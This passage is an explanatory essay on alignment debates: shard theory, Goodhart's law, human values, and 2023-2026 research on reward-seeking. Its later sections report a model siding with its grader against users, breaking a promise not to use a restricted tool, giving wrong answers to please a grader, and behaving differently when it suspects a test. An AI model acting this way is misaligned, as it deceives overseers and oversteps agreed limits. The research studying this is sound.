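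A critic made the related point that Turner's stories about the child and the diamonds still rely on robustness. Turner replied that even if the rewards have to be right in every situation the AI actually meets before it can steer its own training, this is far less demanding than correctly grading every plan it could imagine.

### Soares on reflection

Soares himself criticized Turner's most concrete proposal, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. Turner had described training an AI on a series of increasingly hard tasks, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving real-world mazes. After each success, the AI ends up near a diamond and receives reward. He presented this as a template and expected it to work for some sensible design choices. In December 2022 he added that he wasn't trying to produce a pure diamond maximizer, which he thought would be extremely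 hard.

In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares predicted that the AI would end up with many goals besides diamonds, because tasks that require thinking would also reward things like understanding the world and using memory efficiently. Where the AI did learn something about diamonds, it might care about glittering things or being near diamonds. He also thought a partial success would teach researchers little about how to give a mind a chosen goal.

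Soares's main worry is what happens when the AI starts to notice and resolve conflicts among its goals. Most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one, he says, but they could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about people who are out of sight, or to care less about people in general. The stronger feeling doesn't always win. A person may really enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet stop after thinking it over. Soares concludes that an AI's final values depend heavily on how it resolves such conflicts, and that Turner has given no reason to expect it to end up valuing diamonds.

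Turner replied point by point in the comments. He asked why the AI would care about glittering things instead of diamonds, rather than both. If it has a strong diamond shard when it reflects, that shard will weigh against any plan to adopt values that produce no diamonds. He expected different shards to compromise, for example by using one kind of comet to make diamonds and another to make staples. The urge to mock a rival group is different because it directly opposes other values that the person endorses more. Turner didn't think he had refuted the objection, which he called "a live and legit worry".

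Turner's reply is persuasive for a shard that is already strong when reflection begins. Another commenter doubted that a shard's everyday strength decides the outcome, and expected the few shards most closely tied to reflective thinking, such as a drive to do science or seek power, to matter most. The other shards might be treated like the commenter's own urge to eat ice cream, which their reflective self merely plans around.

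Some readers looked for evidence in how people have changed as they became richer and better educated. One asked, rhetorically, whether humans will stop having children as they get smarter. Another answered that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that birth rates below replacement eventually lead to no descendants. A reader on the first one's side argued that people in rich countries have hardly given up on children, whereas MIRI expects AI not to care about humans at all. Falling birth rates suggest that greater power can change which of their values people act on. But they are weak evidence against Turner's example of his brother, since parents with one child don't obviously care less about that child.

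When someone asked what shard-based agents become in the long run, Turner agreed that many would come to maximize a utility function. He thought this mattered less than it seems, because the agent would adopt the function to serve the values it already had. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo complained that advocates of shard theory ignore its most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. In his example, ordinary concern for other people's welfare can grow into a highly consistent utilitarianism. A brother who became that kind of utilitarian might still care about Turner, but might also sacrifice him for a larger number of strangers.

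### Soares on niceness

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness came from particular circumstances that AI won't share. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, probably by helping them form alliances. But a reputation for honesty could have had the same effect, as could a mind that others can easily read. The details of human kindness also matter, such as how long patience lasts and how people guard against fakers. Empathy may depend on a shortcut in which people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, and an AI might have nothing like it. An AI might also notice that it is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera, and resolve the inconsistency by no longer being nice.

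In his comments on the diamond essay, Turner replied that "contingent" would be a better word than "unnatural", since human development produces niceness predictably. This does not refute most of Soares's argument, because Soares was asking what a different kind of mind would develop.

A reviewer of the shard theory essays argued that designers don't have to repeat evolution, because they can study the mechanisms it produced and build something that does the same job. If caring about others requires modelling them with the same circuits as oneself, the reviewer said, designers should build AI that way. But the reviewer agreed that niceness won't arise by default, and that it is hard to make a value part of an agent's reflection firmly enough for it to last.

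Pope gives a more ambitious reply in his later interview with Filan. He thinks the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by a process as close as possible to the human one. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but a human painter also reproduces things nobody thought to measure, like the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint. Copying the process might likewise preserve parts of human values that we don't know about. Pope thinks the processes are already similar, since brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, with some reinforcement. Soares's point about empathy is that such a broad similarity may not be enough.

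### Three questions about pointers

Raymond Arnold's doubt about classifying the brother essay under the pointers problem was reasonable, because that label covers at least three questions. What in an AI's world model, if anything, corresponds to a human concept such as happiness? How does training make an agent care about a concept it has? How exact does the resulting motivation have to be? The brother essay is about the third question, though it also uses humans as proof that learning can make an agent care about something in its world model.

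Turner had addressed that second matter in July 2022, in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Suppose designers want an AI to value trees. The trained AI will have some concept of a tree, but nobody can predict which part of the network will hold it, so the designers can't write code in advance that finds it and attaches a reward. Turner argues that the genome has much the same limitation, because a brain learns its concepts after birth and they don't end up in predictable places. The genome therefore can't directly specify a circuit that detects thoughts about family and rewards them. It can specify simpler circuits, such as one that responds to cute faces using signals from the eye.

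This gives Turner a better answer to the imagined Yudkowsky, who attributed a brother's care to finely tuned genetic machinery. If Turner is right, there is no such machinery for brothers in particular, and people learn to care about their families well enough from fairly crude rewards.

Several readers thought the genome had more access than this. One observed that animals had systems for regulating hunger, fear and mating long before they had a cortex, and that newer parts of the brain learn to predict signals from those systems. Just thinking about a dangerous person with a weapon can set off the body's old fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this mechanism, but asked for evidence that it reaches abstract concepts.

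Another reader pointed to imprinting. A chick's brain has a simple circuit that responds to large, persistent, moving things nearby, which are usually its parents. The chick then learns to recognize its parents, though at first it can fix on a human or a glider instead. Pope accepted that imprinting works this way. Turner replied that a chick can see its parents, and he couldn't think of a similar signal for "someone is cheating me".

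*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticize shard theory, and a reader of the main shard theory essay likewise cited twin studies. Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution probably never hardcoded it. Genes can affect how well the relevant parts of the brain learn.

Turner first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people. He revised his estimate for several interesting mental events more generally to 8% and then 3% during 2022, and to 30% in October 2024. The last change followed the discovery of gradient routing, a training method that seems to control roughly where a network learns something. Who is right may not matter much for the brother argument, since imprinting also begins with a very rough signal and usually ends with the right parent.

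Whichever account is correct, the human case shows that some learning process produces agents who care about things in their world models. Designers also need to choose what those things will be, and the human case doesn't show that anyone can. Evolution, for example, produced people who use contraception. Introspection doesn't reveal how the process works either. Pope told Filan that people who introspect examine what learning has produced, not the learning itself, and that they shouldn't take the results literally.

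Turner said least about what human concepts correspond to in an AI's world model. In a comment on Demski's post, he recast the compressed pointer as the task of training an AI whose thinking reliably develops into caring about people, "whether or not it has a concept for people". Demski preferred to teach the AI first that its job is to pick up human values, so that later mistakes would be easier to correct. Turner wondered whether that is harder to instil than a more familiar value, such as wanting people to have plenty of resources and the freedom to use them. They eventually agreed that part of their dispute was about words.

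Under Turner's formula, the AI would care in whatever form its concepts allow, but the formula doesn't include a way to tell whether that form is still care for *people*. Wentworth gave a partial answer in the discussion of *Niceness is unnatural*. He said he believed that the things humans value can be expressed in natural abstractions, meaning concepts that many different minds would arrive at, but he was agnostic about whether human values themselves are such a concept. He thought niceness was more likely to be one, but perhaps only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

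In his comment to Demski, Turner suggested considering how he would help someone from an uncontacted tribe who asked for his help but didn't share his picture of the world. He left that question unanswered.

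## Later tests of the argument, 2023 to 2026

### When stronger optimization stops helping

Yudkowsky had admitted that nobody had convincingly written out the conditions for Goodhart's curse. This is partly because the name covers several effects, which Manheim and Garrabrant tried to separate in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Regressional Goodhart is the effect in Turner's raffle, where selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. Every inexact measure has this problem. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a search reaches situations very unlike those in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. For example, wind speed changes with height differently near the ground than it does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule learned near the ground will fail higher up.

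The May 2023 essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* analyzes the regressional case. It models the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. The expected V of options with a very high U depends on the tails of the distributions of V and X, meaning how quickly very large values become rare.

Suppose first that V and X are both normal with mean 0. An option with a score of u then has, on average,

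$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u,$$

which is u/2 if the variances are equal, and u/4 if the error has three times the variance of V. Either way, a higher score still means more V. This is because normal distributions thin out so fast. If both standard deviations are 1, a score of 8 could come from V = 4 and X = 4, or from V = 0 and X = 8, but the even split is about nine million times likelier. The same holds for any error whose tails are lighter than an exponential's, including errors with an upper limit: the harder you select on U, the more V you can expect.

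Heavy-tailed errors are different. When a quantity has heavy tails, as personal wealth does, an enormous value is not much more likely than a slightly more enormous one. The likeliest way to get a very high total is then for one part to supply nearly all of it. If X has much heavier tails than V, that part is almost always X. Mild selection may raise V at first, but as the threshold t increases,

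$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid U \ge t] = E[V].$$

All the extra selection goes into finding large errors, so the chosen option is on average no better than one picked at random. The essay's term for this is catastrophic Goodhart, though with independent errors the expected V never falls below the average. Whether the result is a catastrophe depends on what a typical option is like. A random choice is usually fine for a dish on a menu, but it would be catastrophic for an arrangement of all the matter within reach, because a random arrangement contains no people.

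These results count against the premise that a stronger search must make the errors in a goal more damaging, because it does so only for some distributions. Knowing that a goal is imperfect is therefore not enough to predict whether a stronger search will make its errors more damaging. For Turner's brother, we would need to know how heavy the tails of his errors about Turner are, and nobody has measured that. The essay warns against assuming that errors are normally distributed, since most real quantities have heavier tails.

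One important limit of its model is the assumption that the evaluator's errors are independent of the plans' true value. Plans with large effects on the world probably vary more in true value and are harder to judge. Without independence, the selected plan can be worse than a random one, even if the evaluator is right on average. Dependence can also help, for instance when the best plans come with a proof that is easy to check.

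The other limit is that the model treats optimization as selection, which means drawing many options and keeping those with high scores. A reader objected that neural networks are generally not trained this way. The reply was that selection was a reasonable default, because Gao and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment with language models that reinforcement learning and plain selection went wrong at the same relative rate. The reply also included a question for shard theory about why an AI that writes a plan for human raters would value having an accurate plan and not value misleading the raters. This is the same problem as that of the mother who wants her son to care about hard work and not about her verdict.

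Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied actual optimization in very small worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. In each world they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended it step by step into the other to create ten proxies increasingly far from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy harder and harder while tracking the true reward.

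Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure includes drops of any size, and many of the proxies were far from the true reward, so it isn't the chance that a slightly wrong goal ends badly.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. Everything the agent could do forms a solid with flat faces, and each reward function points in some direction inside it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the agent's first moves increase both. When the agent hits a face, it can only slide along it in a direction that still increases the proxy, which may lead away from the true reward. Each new face forces another turn, which may also reduce the true reward. This is why drops are more common under strong optimization and rarer when the angle is small. They also derive a rule for stopping early that provably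 avoids the drop. For these small worlds, at least, the rule answers Turner's complaint that nobody could say what separates mild optimization from the dangerous kind.

### Humans as paperclippers

This leaves open whether the differences between one person's values and another's are the harmless kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up that question in *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024). Turner was confident in his brother and concluded that the rule about imperfect values must be wrong, whereas Carlsmith starts from the rule and examines what it would imply about people.

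As he states it, the argument for the rule relies on extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values can agree well over the situations people usually face. Extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where the agreement breaks down, so the best outcome under one set of values is no better than a random outcome under the other. The argument applies to humans as well as machines. If it is right, most humans may be "paperclippers" relative to each other, meaning that any of them, given total power, would fill the universe with something the rest consider worthless.

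Carlsmith gives several reasons to take this seriously. Some of his friends endorse the kinds of future that Yudkowsky thought worthless, such as endless repetition of one perfect experience. He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that moral systems agree on everyday cases, such as not stealing from the poor, because people developed all of them to fit those cases, but that the systems diverge when taken to extremes. Utilitarianism might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

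Even people who think very much alike can want opposite extremes. Classical utilitarians would aim for as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering, might prefer that nothing exist. Soares's worry that an AI's values depend on how it resolves its inner conflicts seems to apply to people too. Nothing corrects our values the way reality corrects our false beliefs. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families.

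One possible reply is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, a hypothesis Carlsmith calls "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended". If the rule has no limit, it applies even to your own future self, since reading a book or falling in love could change your values a little.

He doesn't accept that conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He takes the milder view that a great many humans would do far better than paperclips, both in not killing everyone and in making the future a nice place to live. If small differences between humans turn out not to be fatal, that would be some evidence about AIs too.

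He also thinks much of the danger comes from imagining *any* agent as dictator of the universe. People already have different values, and they can live together partly because checks and balances keep any of them from gaining total power. But he doesn't think a balance of power is enough. If those who hold nearly all the power don't care about you at all, you will probably do badly, however many of them there are. A commenter warned against a stronger version of this claim, that any powerful newcomers with different values make us worse off. That would imply that ordinary population growth is bad for everyone already alive, which seems wrong.

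Carlsmith's essay makes it harder to apply the rule to AI and exempt humans without explaining why. It supports Turner's argument less directly, because someone could keep the rule and conclude that the brother is dangerous, which was one of Turner's three options. Still, Carlsmith's most alarming examples are about ideals for an entire universe. A brother with a strange ideal could pursue it in distant galaxies and leave Turner a good life on Earth, as long as he gave some weight to Turner's wishes for their own sake.

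### How people come to care

In Turner's dialogue, the imagined Yudkowsky thinks this kind of care needs complicated machinery built by evolution. Kaj Sotala proposed a simpler mechanism in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023). He argues that people constantly simulate each other, even to decide who takes which end of a table they are carrying. Caring about someone adds one component, which makes you value the outcomes your simulation predicts they would like.

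Sotala has a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls. He has no interest in the dolls, but he likes to think of her enjoying them. If she lost interest, he would want to know, so that he could go on pleasing her. His example resembles the earlier reply that a brother could care about "whatever my brother wants".

Sotala accepts that human evolution determined *when* people feel kind rather than envious or afraid. But unlike Soares, he thinks the motive itself is natural for any mind that can work with others. An AI that follows instructions well must already simulate people fairly well, so progress in capabilities might supply most of what a caring AI needs.

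Sotala has substantial doubts about his own hypothesis. He accepts Soares's point that empathy may depend on having similar minds, though he notes that language models simulate people fairly well despite their very different design. People also override young children's wishes, and views on when to do so depend heavily on culture. An AI might even care about one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's. The least developed part of the hypothesis is the added component. A good con artist simulates his victims very well, so simulation can't be what makes someone kind, and Sotala doesn't explain how to build the component that does.

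In posts from 2025, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, argues that humans have innate social rewards. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant when a friend seems happy and unpleasant when the friend seems to suffer. Approval reward makes it pleasant when people we like or admire think well of us, and it extends to what they *would* think if they could see us. He considers the existing explanations of human kindness, including shard theory, wrong or too vague.

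Byrnes also explains how such rewards can respond to things a person can't currently see. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for one that you only suspect is nearby. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, closing your eyes would be enough to stop the unpleasantness. He thinks the brain learns to predict the innate reaction and that this prediction triggers real reward signals, which is why a hidden spider is still unpleasant to think about and why bad news about a distant friend hurts.

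If he is right, the brother's brain did reward him for how Turner *seemed* to be doing, which makes the brother more like an AI trained on human approval than he first appeared. It also helps explain why the brother can still care about how Turner is really doing.

The errors in these rewards are quite serious. Sympathy gives people a reason to look away from suffering, to decide that the sufferer is really an enemy, or to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually prevents the last of these, because people would be ashamed of it. So two imperfect motives can restrain each other, as Turner's argument requires, though a dictator who began to admire different people might lose that restraint.

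Byrnes's conclusion about AI is mostly pessimistic. Language models imitate humans and therefore show some of the behaviour that approval reward produces, but he doesn't know whether this would last as they become more powerful. He expects the most powerful AI to come from more brain-like reinforcement learning. It would lack approval reward unless programmers deliberately built it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. He expects that if you secretly reward a robot whenever you notice it following a rule, it will want to be noticed following rules.

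This argument is about which rewards produce care, and it implies that Turner's optimism about the brother hardly applies to an AI with different rewards. Its evidence is mostly everyday experience and neuroscience. When a reader suggested experiments, Byrnes replied that he could easily explain most of the possible results either way, so they wouldn't settle much.

### Which child training produces

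In 2023 Turner and several colleagues looked inside a small network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The group identified eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the network went by altering them. This fits the idea that a network can have several goals that are active in different situations. But a maze solver has no representation of being scored, so it couldn't learn to seek a good score, like the child who wants a good verdict.

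A large language model can. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. Here the grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. They made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a coding style f while the developer, D, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse this. The measure is

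$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The comparison is necessary because documents about a coding style might make a model use it more just by mentioning it. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't work well, since a capable model may recognize that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

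They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, without safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. Their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, includes a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turns out to require it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding completed tasks, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

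The late version is a lot like the boy who cares about being judged to work hard. It mostly keeps its promises when it believes honesty scores well, so somebody who saw only those cases would think it honest. In another example, the model answered 4 when a user asked for an odd number but stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

Turner argued in 2022 that an agent trained by reward need not come to want reward. Højmark and colleagues cite him for the point that a model can earn high reward without having any concept of it. Their results don't contradict this, but they show that one large model increasingly acted on its beliefs about reward as training went on.

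The tendency also depends on the situation. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might follow ordinary rules of thumb in conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. Shard theory would predict something like this. If they are right, training may produce both of Turner's children in one model. The test also can't show whether the model wants approval as an end or as a means to something else.

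They suggest that the trend occurs because a habit that helps with one kind of task earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps almost everywhere. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

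Training can also make a trait more common when the trait itself isn't rewarded. In the simplest experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a program learned to choose among a fixed set of actions. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and some actions also had a trait that was correlated with that quality but didn't affect the reward. The program came to choose actions with that trait more often. So a mother who rewards only real hard work could still end up with a son who thinks about her verdict, if hard-working boys happen to do that more often.

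This would make it harder to get the brother's kind of care from ordinary reinforcement learning. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers it far from certain that fitness-seeking motivations will arise. What developers reward also seems to matter a lot. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations from fields like health and education. The models improved on most of more than 50 alignment benchmarks.

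Those scores can't show whether training made the models care about truthfulness itself or only seek reward, because a model that seeks reward will also try to do well on an alignment benchmark. Running the contrastive test on the same models before and after training would be more informative. If the trained models care about truthfulness itself, they should remain truthful even when they believe the grader rewards lying.
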